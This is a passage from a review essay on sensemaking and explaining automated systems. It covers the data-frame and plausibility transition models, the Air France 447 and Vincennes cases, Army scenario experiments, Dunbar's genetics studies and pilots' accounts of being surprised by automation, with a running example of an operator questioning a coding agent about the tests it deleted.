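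Some evidence suggests that people stop too early once they have an answer. According to *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of psychological studies, people tend to explain an inconsistency using what they know about causes. If a plausible explanation is available, they may then overlook the inconsistency, even if the explanation is false. This closely resembles preserving a frame. But those explanations came from people's own knowledge, and an operator might examine a machine's answer more or less critically than her own idea, so the studies support the argument about agents only indirectly.

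### What a series of questions can do

The foil in a why-question, the alternative the asker has in mind, is evidence about the asker's frame. An agent asked why it deleted the tests rather than reporting the failures can infer that the operator thinks the failures mattered. It could answer by rejecting that assumption and explaining that the failures revealed no fault, because the tests check a feature the project has since removed.

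A user can also ask again, which is why *Contrastive Explanations of Plans* treats explanation as a repeated process. The user asks why a plan contains one action rather than another, and the software adds the user's alternative as a constraint and solves the planning problem again. The user then compares the two plans and asks about the next difference. Someone who thought her route was shorter might find that it needs a second vehicle, and realise that the planner was keeping the number of vehicles down.

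The coding agent's operator could change frames in a similar way. After the answer "because the tests failed", she might ask why these three failed when the others passed, and learn that they all call a function that no longer exists. If she then asks why anyone would keep tests for a missing function, she has already begun to doubt that the failures mattered, and her later foils come from a different frame.

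Filippova (2022) and her co-authors include some of this in their definition of an effective explanation. It should be complete, which includes stating the contrast case. It should be coherent, meaning that what the person learns also holds for other contrast cases. It should also be interactive, so that contradictions with the person's generalisation can be found and resolved. Requiring coherence is close to requiring a correct frame, because it rules out an answer that is true of one action but misleading about the next.

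Another approach lets people answer the questions themselves. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe simplified models of an AI system as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. A person with such a model can work out what would happen if an input changed, or compare two cases, without outside help. The researchers value this ability but think that handing over a model may make explanation harder than it needs to be.

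The two accounts are most similar when researchers judge an explanation by what people can do afterwards. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature on explainable AI, proposes that a successful explanation should let the user correctly predict what the system will do, including in cases it gets wrong. An operator who understands why the agent deleted these three tests, but expects it to delete any test that fails, would predict its behavior badly.

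A single contrastive answer is enough when the operator's frame is right and she lacks one fact. It can also correct a wrong frame if it happens to mention something that doesn't fit the frame, as the project notes did. A series of questions can correct more, if she has time to ask them and stays curious after the first plausible answer. The sensemaking account is the better guide when she doesn't know what to ask, or when the situation keeps changing while she asks. Only the sensemaking account covers an operator who has explained the anomaly away and so asks nothing.

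### Collected cases of explaining

Most of the arguments so far are about what an explanation should contain. Klein and two other psychologists, Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller, also wanted to know how people explain things outside the laboratory. *Explaining Explanation For "Explainable AI"* (Hoffman, Klein and Mueller, 2018) outlined a programme that included studying cases in which people explained computer systems in natural settings. By 2021 the group had collected 73 cases of people reacting to unexpected information and trying to work out what had happened.

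Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, narrowed these 73 cases to 23, preferring those with more detail about someone's reasoning and more reliable sources. The cases came from books, magazines, newspapers and social media, and included the crash of Air France flight 447, the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* and an account of how the Go-playing program AlphaGo works. Both sets were convenience samples. The researchers set no criteria in advance for the larger set because they did not want to exclude any type of incident.

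Klein examined all 23 cases himself. For each, he imagined being the person in the incident, trying to understand it with the information available at the time. He then generalised from the cases to a model. This was not formal coding, in which several people independently label the same material and check how often they agree. The paper suggests that future researchers might code the trigger, the causes a person started from, the steps in the story, the discrepancies between steps and the ways people repaired them.

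Surprise and the wish to overcome ignorance each triggered explaining. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* adds that the kind of explanation people want depends on when they want it. New users tend to need what the review calls a global explanation, an account of how the whole system works. People already using the system tend to need a local explanation of why it acted as it did in a particular case.

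The cases suggest that this division is not sharp. Most concerned events and a few concerned systems or beliefs, but Klein and colleagues found that the same model fitted both. They argue that people build a story in either case, about how something happened or how a device works. Explaining a single event also requires some general knowledge. For example, nobody could explain the Air France crash without knowing when the aircraft's stall warning turns itself off.

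Psychologists disagree about what surprise is. Foster and Keane treat it as a person's sense of how hard something will be to explain. In one of their experiments, participants read about a woman who goes swimming and afterwards finds that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. Turquoise is more surprising because it is harder to explain. Reisenzein and colleagues emphasize the failed prediction instead. If Foster and Keane are right, an easy explanation could remove a surprise without changing the expectations that produced it.

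People also explain things to themselves. Klein and colleagues write that doing so adds to people's stock of possible causes and enriches their mental models. If so, an explanation from someone else can contribute to self-explanation but cannot replace it. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, complain that discussions of explainable AI pay little attention to abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. They would like AI systems to let people observe and analyse such reasoning, and to treat it as a skill people can learn.

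### The plausibility transition model

Klein and colleagues' model describes how people build a story after a trigger and decide whether to believe it. It develops two parts of the data-frame model. People judge plausibility both when they elaborate a frame, to decide whether to accept an addition, and when they look for a new frame.

To explain an outcome, a person begins with leverage points, which are the causes she considers and the cues she notices. These depend on her causal repertoire, the range of causes she can think of for a given outcome. The causes may include someone's decision, a physical force, missing or incorrect data, or a mistaken belief. She builds a chain of states from these leverage points, starting at State 0 and ending at State N, the outcome that needs explaining.

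She tests each transition in the chain by imagining it. If the causes she knows about seem sufficient to produce the next state, she moves on. If they do not, there is a plausibility gap, which she experiences as mental strain. She can try to close the gap in four ways:

- She can gather more information.
- She can check the quality of the data that created the gap, often hoping for a reason to disregard them.
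- She can make an assumption.
- She can expand the story with further causes and relationships.

She has to judge plausibility twice, because she also has to decide whether the repair is believable. Each method can help her reach the truth, but the last three can equally well preserve a wrong frame. The model does not separate these two uses, because they feel the same to the person doing them.

If the initial story is wrong, anomalies keep accumulating and she has to work harder to explain them away. When the strain becomes too great, she loses faith in the story and looks for another, or becomes more willing to consider one she had dismissed. Klein and colleagues take this idea of "snap-back" from earlier work by Cohen, Freeman and Thompson. It explains why a person who has been preserving a frame starts to question it at one moment rather than another, which the data-frame model had not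 explained.

Someone asking a why-question stops when the story seems plausible enough and resolves whatever triggered the search. Other researchers have criticised people for settling for shallow explanations. Klein and colleagues reply that there is always another question to ask, so everyone has to stop at some point.

### Air France 447 and the USS Vincennes

Klein and colleagues apply the model to Air France flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft also lost the automatic protections that normally kept it from stalling (losing lift because the wings meet the air too steeply). The pilot flying apparently did not know this. In Klein and colleagues' reconstruction, he believed the aircraft could not stall, and he kept climbing steeply.

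When the airspeed readings returned, the stall warning sounded. This made little sense to the pilot given his belief, and he continued to climb. Then the aircraft became so slow that the warning stopped, which he probably took as a good sign. A more experienced colleague seems to have taken over and correctly lowered the nose, but as the aircraft gained speed the warning came back. The warning was now sounding when the crew did the right thing and stopping when they did the wrong thing, and they had not resolved this contradiction before the aircraft fell into the ocean.

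A correct answer can still be useless, as the warning's silence shows. If the pilot had asked why the warning stopped, he could have been told truthfully that the conditions for it no longer applied, which would have fitted his belief that the danger had passed. The equally true answer that he was flying too slowly for the warning to work would have conflicted with that belief. No instrument gave him either answer, and he may have felt no need to ask.

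In the second example, a person chose the wrong story. In 1988 the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. Each story conflicted with some of the data. He found the conflicts in the airliner story harder to explain away, so he rejected it, and his ship shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner.

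As the model describes, the captain compared two frames, considered the anomalies in both and chose the one that caused him less strain. The model can therefore explain why a person changes or keeps a frame, but an operator cannot use the absence of strain as a sign that she is right.

In a third case, a longer account changed a frame where a short answer might not have. During the siege at Waco, Texas, the behaviour of a religious group, the Branch Davidians, had seemed irrational to outsiders. The writer Malcolm Gladwell described the beliefs that led to the group's actions, and Klein and colleagues report that by the end of his article the behaviour made a lot of sense. However, this is their own reaction as readers, and a skilful writer can also make a false story plausible.

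### How far the cases support the model

Klein and colleagues worked from published accounts, which authors usually arrange as stories. This biases the evidence toward the conclusion that people explain events by building stories. Choosing the cases with the most detail about someone's reasoning would have strengthened that bias. The Air France pilots could not describe what they had been thinking, so their beliefs in the example are inferred from what they did.

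One person selected and read the cases and developed the model from them. He had also helped to develop the data-frame model, which the paper acknowledges as a clear influence. The 23 cases show that his model can describe a wide variety of incidents, but not that it describes them better than another model would, because nobody applied a rival model to the same cases.

Klein and colleagues compare their concept of plausibility with its closest rivals through argument. Connell and Keane judge plausibility by how well a scenario fits prior knowledge, measured by how many versions of it a person can recall or construct. A bottle that falls off a shelf and smashes is plausible because people can easily imagine how it happened, but a bottle that falls and melts is not. Klein and colleagues object that this account was not designed for choices like the Vincennes captain's. Their own concept fits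 that choice better but is harder to measure. Researchers can count versions of a scenario, but they have no agreed way to measure strain except by asking people about it or inferring it from their choices, and the latter would be circular.

They also concede that stories have limits as explanations. A story usually puts causes in a sequence, so it can fail to explain an event that several causes produced together. This matters for automated agents, whose surprising behaviour often depends on a combination of settings, inputs and history.

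The paper makes three predictions. People's judgements of plausibility should vary with traits such as curiosity, tolerance for uncertainty and the need for closure. Their efforts to close a gap should stop abruptly once the story makes sense to them. And the gaps they notice should follow the steps of the story more closely than probabilities or logical arguments. Many theories would predict the first. The second is riskier, and a researcher could test it by recording how often operators look for new information in the minutes after a surprise.

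### Agreeing on what matters

The plausibility transition model concerns one person building a story, but an explanation usually involves two people, who may pay attention to different things. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) start from this point in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*. They accept the data-frame model as a suitable framework, but "data" and "frame" already have narrower meanings in AI research. They therefore replace "data" with "features" and "frame" with "relevance", the rationale by which a person selects those features.

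The explainer and the explainee (the person receiving the explanation) each attend to some of a situation's many features. The features a person selects form her situation model, S. Her definition of relevance, R, may rest on individual features, a cluster of them, a belief that lets her make predictions, or a policy that links situations to actions. Explanation works by aligning the two people's models. The aim is S₁ ≈ S₂ and R₁ ≈ R₂, where ≈ means an approximate and provisional match.

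Two people can look at the same evidence and still disagree about what it means. Baber and colleagues illustrate this with a training exercise for intelligence analysts, in which witnesses and documents mention boxes of "machine parts", boxes of "electricals" and shoeboxes of white powder. One analyst believes that all the boxes contain the powder and that the other labels are meant to mislead. To persuade a colleague who disagrees, she has to change how he judges the labels, because pointing to them again won't help.

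Either person can align or challenge, over either the situation model or relevance. That gives four kinds of exchange, shown here with the coding agent.

| | Aligning | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation model** | The agent points to the list of obsolete tests in the project notes | The operator disputes whether that list is the one to go by |
| **Relevance** | The agent explains that a test for a removed feature says nothing about whether the program works | The operator asks what it would have done if the tests had failed but were not on the list |

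Baber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that few AI systems supported all of this. LIME, for example, leaves the user to infer why the features in its chart mattered. Some planning systems can justify their actions when people ask, which helps with alignment. But designers had given less attention to how people could challenge a system, and Baber and colleagues doubt that a system that can answer why-questions necessarily lets people challenge it. They also warn that many AI systems work from correlations, which users may mistake for causes. An operator could then build a causal story from a true answer that contained no causal claim.

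They apply the model to a road-traffic task that Baber and Morar studied in 2017. Participants looked at a map and at a chart of traffic density and flow for one motorway ramp. They chose an action, gave a reason and stated how they read the chart. A computer then showed its solution, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer before submitting it.

Participants often failed to notice when the computer was referring to a different ramp. They also missed its misreadings of the chart, especially when it also referred to the wrong ramp. The computer's reason could be sound for the ramp it was referring to, so checking the reasoning would not reveal the problem. Participants tended to treat the computer's solution as something to confirm. Baber and colleagues think this is most troublesome when a system is right more than about 80 per cent of the time but not always,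 because users then have to check its advice in more detail than they would if it were poor or perfect.

The experiment shows that people can miss a mismatch in situation models even when both versions are on the screen. It gives less support to the proposed remedy, because Baber and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier study and did not test whether participants would have done better with a way to challenge the computer.

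### Sensebreaking

In all of these exchanges, somebody has already seen a need to explain. A colleague can also step in when a person thinks she already understands. Organisational researchers call this sensebreaking: rejecting, invalidating or disrupting another person's understanding. Kaffka, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2024) added it to the data-frame model, which they thought neglected the influence of other people, in *The social forming of professionals' adaptive performance*.

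Kaffka and colleagues distinguish three forms and connect each to an activity in the model. Questioning is a brief, unwelcome interruption, such as a flat rejection, that makes a person stop and doubt her frame. Redirecting draws her attention to something else within what she already knows, and helps her elaborate or preserve a frame. In reframing, the other person challenges her assumptions, which can lead her to replace the frame. They also include sensedemanding, in which a person seeks information from others by asking questions and checking her interpretation against theirs. An operator's why-question to an agent is an example.

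The researchers interviewed 20 professionals about a recent complex problem and observed one shift in the intensive care unit of a Dutch hospital. They found the interviewees through their own professional networks. Two staff members who had been on the ward checked the field notes. The researchers described the study as exploratory. They concluded that sensedemanding and sensebreaking help people notice unusual cues and switch from one sensemaking activity to another.

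One exchange on the ward shows how difficult it is to identify such changes. A senior nurse and a baby's father were changing the baby's nappy. He remarked that his daughter was receiving more than 400 of a pain medication, when a normal adult dose was 100 to 200. The nurse said she had not known that, began a sentence about what was normal and broke off. She then told him how important he and the baby's mother were to their daughter, and a little later asked whether they were going to lunch. He looked at his watch and nodded, and the parents left.

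Kaffka and colleagues reasonably interpret the father's remark as sensebreaking for the nurse, and her interrupted sentence as evidence that she had started to question her frame. They also conclude that her question about lunch led the father to reframe the situation, from his daughter's medication to his own need to eat. But he may have only changed the subject and gone to lunch just as worried as before, and an observer might not be able to tell this from a change of frame.

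The exchange also shows that disrupting someone's thinking does not always improve it. The father had noticed a possible anomaly, and the conversation moved away from it. The published account does not establish whether the dose was right, so the nurse may have spared him needless worry or drawn his attention away from a real dosing error.

An automated agent that interrupted its operator would face the same risk, and would also need to know roughly what she believed. A why-question with an explicit foil gives the agent a clue to her beliefs. An operator who is content with the wrong frame doesn't ask one, so the agent would have to infer her frame from what she does or ask her what she expects to happen next.

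## Scenario experiments with experts and novices

People often have to question their own understanding because no colleague is there to challenge it. Klein's group thought experts might do this better than novices, and the Army project included three experiments on the subject in its last year. Most of the participants worked in Information Operations, the branch that tries to influence what people in an area think and do. In Bosnia, that could mean winning support for a school that Serb and Bosniac teenagers would share.

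### Thinking aloud over situation reports

For Experiment 1, Sieck and colleagues used recordings from the project's first year, in which eleven officers read a series of situation reports about peacekeeping in Bosnia and paused occasionally to explain what they thought was going on. Their commanding officer had designated five of them as experts. The experts averaged about four years in Information Operations and the novices about one, although both groups had been in the Army for about two decades.

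Each scenario combined three story lines with some irrelevant messages. In one scenario, refugees were moving into camps for the winter, the Army had to keep its supply routes open, and sewage was building up in one of the camps. The sewage eventually caused a cholera outbreak, which spread when people left for a second camp.

Two coders who did not know the hypotheses divided each officer's account into single statements and classified them. Among the novices' statements about understanding the situation, 61 per cent elaborated a frame, 37 per cent questioned one and 2 per cent compared frames. The experts' figures were 64, 32 and 5 per cent. Differences this small could easily arise by chance. The similarity between the groups is consistent with the data-frame model, in which experts reason much as novices do but with richer material.

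The questioning category was broad, however. It included requests for information and admissions of not understanding, neither of which requires doubting the current frame. It was also meant to include remarks about anomalies, but the coders found none. The experiment therefore shows that experts and novices asked for information at about the same rate, but it provides little evidence of how either group reacts when something does not fit the frame. With only 11 people, it could also have missed a real difference.

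Sieck and colleagues put more weight on how the officers moved from understanding to action. Among experts, 22 per cent of statements were about what to do, compared with 11 per cent among novices. Experts also tended to work out the situation before proposing actions, while novices mixed the two. The probabilities of seeing differences this large by chance were 0.06 and 0.10, both above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

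Another problem is that the measure of order increases with the length of the account. The researchers numbered each officer's statements from first to last, then subtracted the average position of the statements about understanding the situation from the average position of those about action. The result was 13.2 for experts and 3.8 for novices. But someone who makes five statements about understanding and then five about action scores 5, while someone who makes 20 of each in the same order scores 20. The experts generally had more to say, which could account for part of the gap.

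Experts also hedged less, using words such as "maybe" and "possibly" 0.16 times per statement, against 0.27 for novices. This difference too fell short of significance (p = 0.085), and the test treated 232 statements as independent although they came from only 11 people. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that experts succeed by staying uncommitted.

### The Afghan governor

Experiment 2a had 60 participants. Twenty were members of the public from around Dayton, Ohio, with no military background. Another 23 had almost finished their Information Operations training but had no field experience, and 17 had worked in the field. Colleagues nominated four of those 17 as experts, though several participants objected that the field was too new to have experts.

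The participants read a one-page account of a real case from 2002. The governor of an Afghan province had supported the new government and had no record of building militias or trafficking drugs. Then reports came in that he had met adversaries of the United States more than once. He had also been away for two or three weeks, apparently for good reasons, and he gave a roundabout answer when an American officer asked him about the meetings. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the situation, thought aloud about it, said what else they wanted to know, and rated their confidence again.

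The account left out the ending, which was that the governor had been trying to build good relations with every important group in his province. The major who told the researchers the story at first thought the governor did not realise how the meetings looked to Americans. He accepted the true explanation about two months after the first report, when he and a senior leader he trusted met the governor.

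| | Public (20) | Trained, no field experience (23) | Field experience (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hypotheses | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Considered that he was pro-American | 50% | 17% | 47% |
| Considered that he was being pragmatic | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned evidence against him | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Wanted to suspend judgement | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Mentioned Afghan culture | 5% | 22% | 53% |

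The field group considered more hypotheses than the trainees, but not significantly more than the public. The trainees were also the least likely to consider that the governor might be friendly. A little training may have narrowed their thinking, or people who choose this career may differ from the public in other ways, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Questioning the evidence against the governor became more common with experience, though the difference between the field group and the public just missed significance (p = 0.052). The difference is also hard to interpret, because the same remark can belong to different activities in the data-frame model. A participant who doubts the reports of the governor's meetings is questioning her frame if she already thinks he is hostile, but preserving it if she thinks he is friendly. The coders recorded only whether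 a participant doubted the evidence.

The result for suspending judgement is weaker than it looks in the table, because the two coders initially agreed on only 56 per cent of the responses. For culture, they agreed on 90 per cent, and the difference between groups was the clearest (0.003). Sieck and colleagues made well over a dozen comparisons in this experiment, so one result near the threshold could be due to chance, though the result for culture probably isn't.

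But people who mentioned culture seldom reached the explanation. The "pragmatic" category matched the governor's bridge-building, and its percentages amount to only three of the 60 participants who considered the right answer: two people with field experience, one member of the public and none of the trainees.

### The Kosovo bus

The same people took part in Experiment 2b, which focused on the questions they asked about an anomaly. The scenario also came from a real case. American peacekeepers in Kosovo were escorting a bus that took Serb students from their enclave to college, with one armoured vehicle in front and another behind. A bomb had killed 17 people on a bus some years earlier. To save money, the commander cut the escort to one vehicle and then to none, leaving a lightly armed guard on board and surveillance from the air. Daily ridership fell from 60–80 to 50–60 after the first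 cut, and then to 10.

About three-quarters of the participants identified the fall in riders as the main problem, whatever their experience. The researchers then looked for the questions "Why did the students stop riding?" and "Who decides whether they ride?"

Someone who asks why the students stopped is looking for a cause of the anomaly, but still within the existing frame, which assumes that college students decide for themselves how to get to class. They could question that assumption by asking who makes the decision. If someone else does, the students' own opinions of the guard and the surveillance matter less, and the Army has been showing its security videos to the wrong audience.

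This had happened in Kosovo. When Army teams asked the students why they were no longer riding, they blamed the lack of security, which fitted the Army's frame. The commander was not satisfied and sent the teams back to find out why the students felt unsafe. This time some said that they would like to go to college but their mothers would not let them. The Americans had assumed that college students made their own decisions, and even their cultural adviser, a Serb by birth, had not foreseen the problem. A why-question eventually changed the frame, but only because the commander rejected the first plausible answer. Teams then visited about 80 homes, and the number of riders rose to 20 to 30 a day for the rest of the term.

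In the experiment, people with field experience asked both questions more often.

| | Public (20) | Trained, no field experience (23) | Field experience, not nominated (13) | Nominated experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why not ride?" | 10% | 4% | 23% | 50% |
| "Who decides?" | 5% | 9% | 23% | 50% |

The 50 per cent for experts is two people out of four. In the whole field group, including the experts, five of 17 people asked each question, compared with three of the 43 people without field experience. Both differences were significant (p = 0.02), but they depend on very few people. If one fewer person in the field group had asked, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. The coders initially agreed on 92 per cent of responses for each question, which is high but still left about five disagreements to settle by discussion, when only eight people were finally credited with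 asking each question.

Experience did not make people more accurate. Only three of the 60 participants mentioned the students' families, and the published statistics imply that just one of them had field experience. The coders gave credit for challenging the assumption even when the suggested alternative was wrong, so suspecting that gang leaders controlled the students also counted as asking who decides.

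Participants' average confidence in their understanding of the whole situation started at 70 per cent or above in every group and rose after they had thought aloud. This shows that people can feel they understand a situation better after talking it through, even if they have learned nothing new about it. The ratings do not prove overconfidence, because participants were not rating a guess about the cause.

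Sieck and colleagues conclude that the experienced officers' questions were exactly the kind needed to build a useful frame. The experiment could not test whether the officers would have built one, because the procedure provided no answers to their questions. In a stronger experiment, researchers would answer each question truthfully and then check who reached the right explanation.

### Setting out to explain an odd result

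The idea for the bus experiment came from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who had studied how people handle results that contradict their hypotheses. In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (1989), Dunbar gave 20 students a computer simulation of a genetics laboratory, from which they could get answers, and asked them to find out how certain genes in a bacterium controlled the production of an enzyme.

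The training gave the students a misleading frame. They first learned about genes that switch enzyme production on when there is food. Then they studied three new genes, labelled I, O and P. I and O worked the opposite way, blocking production until food arrived, and P did nothing. The students could remove a gene, choose an amount of food and see how much enzyme the bacterium made.

All the students began by looking for a gene that switched enzyme production on. Removing that gene should have made the enzyme disappear, but removing P changed nothing, and removing I or O increased production. The students then took three different approaches.

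Six kept looking for an "on" gene but changed what counted as evidence. At first they wanted to see no enzyme, but now they accepted the lowest amount. Production was lowest when P was missing, so they concluded that P was the controller and ignored their own experiments that contradicted this. Another seven searched systematically for a combination of missing genes that would stop production, and eventually gave up.

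The remaining seven set themselves the new goal of explaining why production had gone up, which led some of them to try giving the bacterium no food. This experiment produced the best clue, although it seemed pointless to anyone looking for an "on" gene. Without I or O, the bacterium made enzyme even when it had nothing to digest. Five of the seven worked out that the genes were blocking production, and nobody in the other two groups did.

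The successful students ran no more experiments and took no longer than the others. But they had chosen their own strategy, so they may have been better at this kind of problem. Dunbar addressed this in a second study with another 20 students. He changed P so that it switched production on, which let the students reach their original goal and move on. Nineteen of them found the role of P. Fourteen discovered that I and O blocked production, compared with five in the first study, even though the full mechanism was more complicated.

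The second study supports his view that the goal had been the obstacle, but not quite conclusively. A working "on" gene also gave the students something to compare I and O with, which may have made the blocking easier to recognise.

Asking why worked for Dunbar's students, but in the bus case "who decides?" was the more searching question. The questions differed in what they assumed. "Why did production go up?" did not presuppose an "on" gene, and the students answered it with experiments whose results did not depend on what they believed. The peacekeepers asked people, who could give an answer that fit the peacekeepers' existing frame.

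Professional scientists seem to pay more attention to anomalies than the students did. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes spending a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recording their weekly meetings. He and Lisa Baker analysed four meetings in one laboratory. Eighteen of the 40 results for which the scientists had made a prediction were unexpected. Ten of these contradicted the hypothesis, and eight of the ten led someone to propose a new one.

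Colleagues in the group did much of this work, making 176 contributions about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones. These proportions may not be typical, because Dunbar chose this laboratory for its many unexpected findings. He also found, however, that scientists ignored an unexpected result when it came early in a project and did not concern a central assumption of their field. He points out that volunteers in psychology experiments are usually in this position. Operators in their first weeks with a new agent are too, if the comparison holds outside science.

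Questioning can also go too far. Sieck and colleagues cite Dunbar's related finding that very experienced scientists sometimes threw out good data that confirmed their hypothesis.

### Prompting people to question a frame

More recently, researchers have tested whether a prompt can get people to start questioning their frame. The psychologists Betsy Lehman and Elizabeth Veinott used the data-frame model to study everyday situations with several possible explanations. In one, a woman eats at a new restaurant with coworkers and is ill the next day. Most people think first of food poisoning, but she could have caught something from a coworker.

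In *Questioning in sensemaking*, Lehman and Veinott (2023) asked 125 undergraduates to divide 100 points among three explanations for each of four such scenarios. Half then read a "What if?" statement, which in the restaurant scenario asked them to imagine that the group had eaten somewhere else and the person had fallen ill anyway. The other half read a question unrelated to the cause. All the students then divided the points again.

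Among people who read the "What if?" statement, the leading explanation lost 25 points on average, compared with 5 in the other group. The main alternative gained 15 points, compared with 2 in the other group. A third explanation, which the statement did not favour, gained 9 points, also compared with 2. The third explanation's gain suggests that people did more than follow a hint, though the statement does hint strongly, because imagining an illness without the restaurant is close to being told that the restaurant was not to blame.

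These scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment measured how much people changed their views, not whether their views became more accurate. The same prompt could lead someone to abandon a correct frame. Lehman and Veinott also report that the technique had not worked in an earlier study, in which participants had to think of the changes themselves. An operator may therefore need to get the "What if?" from another source, and whoever supplies it must already have an alternative in mind.

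Some people may question a frame more readily because other explanations come to them easily. *Easy Does It* (Lehman and Veinott, 2022), an exploratory study of ambiguous social situations, found that participants' willingness to consider an unexpected outcome correlated most strongly with how easily they could generate explanations. The correlation doesn't establish causation, but it fits the model's emphasis on a person's stock of frames. *The Question of Questioning* (Lehman, 2024), a dissertation at Michigan Technological University, extended this work to seven studies. They examined how people question frames unprompted, tested three strategies based on imagining that part of a situation had been different, and applied one of the strategies to academic hiring.

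### Teaching operators to ask

The Army participants had no machine to supervise, and they could read at their own pace with the important facts already picked out. An operator has to notice the anomaly among everything else an agent is doing, sometimes with seconds to respond. Dunbar's simulation is closer to the operator's task because his students had to discover how a hidden mechanism worked by acting on it, but the mechanism did not change while they thought.

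The officers' questions were simple enough to teach. Sieck and colleagues proposed giving trainees a scenario, letting them respond, and then showing them what the most experienced participants had said. They planned to give the Army these exercises but had not yet measured whether trainees asked better questions afterwards.

A related study suggests that the benefit would be narrow. *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (Phillips and Battaglia, 2003) describes how ten Marine lieutenants led a simulated platoon through a series of ambushes while an expert coached them. Each ambush could go wrong in a different way, for example because the enemy force was larger than expected. Practice on one kind of trap did not help the lieutenants anticipate another, even when the terrain and mission were the same. However, they improved significantly when a new scenario, on slightly different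 ground, contained a trap they had practised.

Phillips and Battaglia also suggest two exercises aimed at frames, though they had not tested either. One leads trainees towards a wrong interpretation and then gives them a fact that should make them doubt it. In the other, adapted from a "crystal ball" technique by Cohen and colleagues, a trainer tells trainees that their explanation is wrong and asks for a different one that fits the same data. This second exercise leaves people to think of the alternative themselves, as in Lehman and Veinott's unsuccessful study, but it rules out their first answer.

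The lieutenants' results suggest that operators would benefit more from practising questions about their particular agent than from general advice to stay open-minded. When a coding agent deletes some tests, its operator will probably ask why. The counterpart of "who decides?" would be to ask whether the deletion came from the agent's own judgement, a project note, or an instruction she gave an hour earlier and has forgotten. A course could teach her to ask that every time, but she would still need access to the records that contain the answer and enough knowledge of the project to recognise it.

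## Pilots' accounts of being surprised by automation

Pilots have to keep flying while they work out what their aircraft is doing, whereas an operator can pause a coding agent and read its records. Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots about how they do this and where it goes wrong. The interviews were part of the first year of Man4Gen, a European Union research project on how crews keep control of modern airliners after something unexpected. They helped the project choose questions for its later simulator experiments.

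### Twenty pilots and 48 surprises

The 20 pilots worked for several western European airlines. Some were first officers with little experience, but most were very experienced. Fourteen were instructors or examiners, and the group averaged 10,892 flight hours.

Each interview lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Pilots described recent situations that had surprised them, dangerous or not, and the interviewers asked follow-up questions. The pilots then talked about common sources of surprise and how they dealt with them. From the transcripts, the researchers extracted 48 cases and labelled them with the activities of the data-frame model. They identified nine kinds of difficulty and published one case to illustrate each.

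| Difficulty | Published case |
|---|---|
| Nothing draws attention to the problem | A crew believes the autopilot is flying, but it has disconnected |
| A disturbance builds up unnoticed | The autopilot corrects too slowly in turbulence, and within seconds the aircraft can leave its assigned altitude |
| Data conflict | An airspeed warning comes on, but the airspeed displays agree |
| The crew settle on a narrow interpretation | A crew mistakes a fuel imbalance for a leak |
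| The situation changes suddenly | A captain presses the wrong button while approaching the runway, and the aircraft climbs at full power |
| The crew don't know enough about the system | A warning indicates the wrong descent path because the airport's air pressure figure was inaccurate |
| Goals compete | A captain worrying about turbulence in the cabin forgets that he is the pilot flying |
| The cause remains uncertain | The autopilot keeps disconnecting |
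| Roles and communication break down | Four pilots and a technician disagree about how to land with a faulty nose wheel |

Pilots reported conflicting data more often than any other difficulty. One case, the argument over the nose wheel, was mainly a problem between people rather than an automation surprise.

The first case in the table shows a weakness of any system that explains itself only when asked. The crew had forgotten to engage the second autopilot before landing. When they broke off the landing to climb away, the first autopilot disconnected, as it does on that aircraft when it is the only one engaged. The nose still rose, because the autopilot had earlier adjusted the trim to raise it. The crew expected this, so they had no reason to ask for an explanation.

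Rankin and colleagues classify this as preserving a frame, although the crew had not noticed any anomaly to explain away. Their wider definition covers two problems that need different remedies. A crew that has dismissed a warning may need a reason to take it seriously, but this crew needed to notice that the autopilot was off.

### The crew-aircraft model

Rankin and colleagues described these cases by combining the data-frame model with an earlier model of control by Hollnagel and Woods. In the earlier model, events change a person's frame, the frame guides the person's actions, and the actions lead to new events. The combined crew-aircraft model has one such loop for the pilot flying and another for the pilot monitoring, both connected to the aircraft. The pilots connect their loops by talking to each other.

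Pilots also have an outer loop for anticipation, in which they use the current frame to imagine what will happen next. These expectations influence where they look. The interviewees called this "staying ahead of the aircraft" and saw it as a way to avoid surprises altogether.

The wrong-button case shows how the loops interact. The captain was new to the aircraft and wanted to disengage the autothrottle, which controls engine power. He instead pressed the nearby go-around button, which makes the automation abandon the landing. The aircraft climbed 600 to 700 feet before he disconnected the automatic systems. His frame included a plan to continue the approach, which no longer applied.

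The first officer, who was supervising the captain, told him only that he had hit the go-around button. The captain then did the right thing, although it took him some time. This brief remark is the closest thing to an explanation during a surprise in any of the nine cases, and it came from someone who could see both the captain's mistake and his confusion. The captain might have worked it out as quickly alone, so the case doesn't prove that the remark helped.

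Rankin and colleagues added two activities to the data-frame model. **Rapid frame-switching** means replacing a frame within seconds because the plan it contains no longer works. The captain knew what a go-around was but still needed time to switch to it. **Abandoning the search for a frame** means that the pilot stops trying to explain the problem and concentrates on controlling the aircraft, using a familiar frame such as flying by hand.

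The activities were less separate in these cases than they appear in a diagram. A crew might question a frame, look for another, return to the first and question it again within a short time. Crews also sometimes elaborated one frame while comparing it with others. The crew-aircraft model shows how the pilots and the aircraft affect one another, but it doesn't predict which activity will follow a particular surprise.

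### An airspeed warning that the displays contradicted

One crew was descending early in the morning, after a long flight, when a warning indicated that the airspeed sensors disagreed. The pilots checked both main airspeed displays and the standby instrument, and all three showed the same speed. They concluded that the warning system was faulty and continued the descent.

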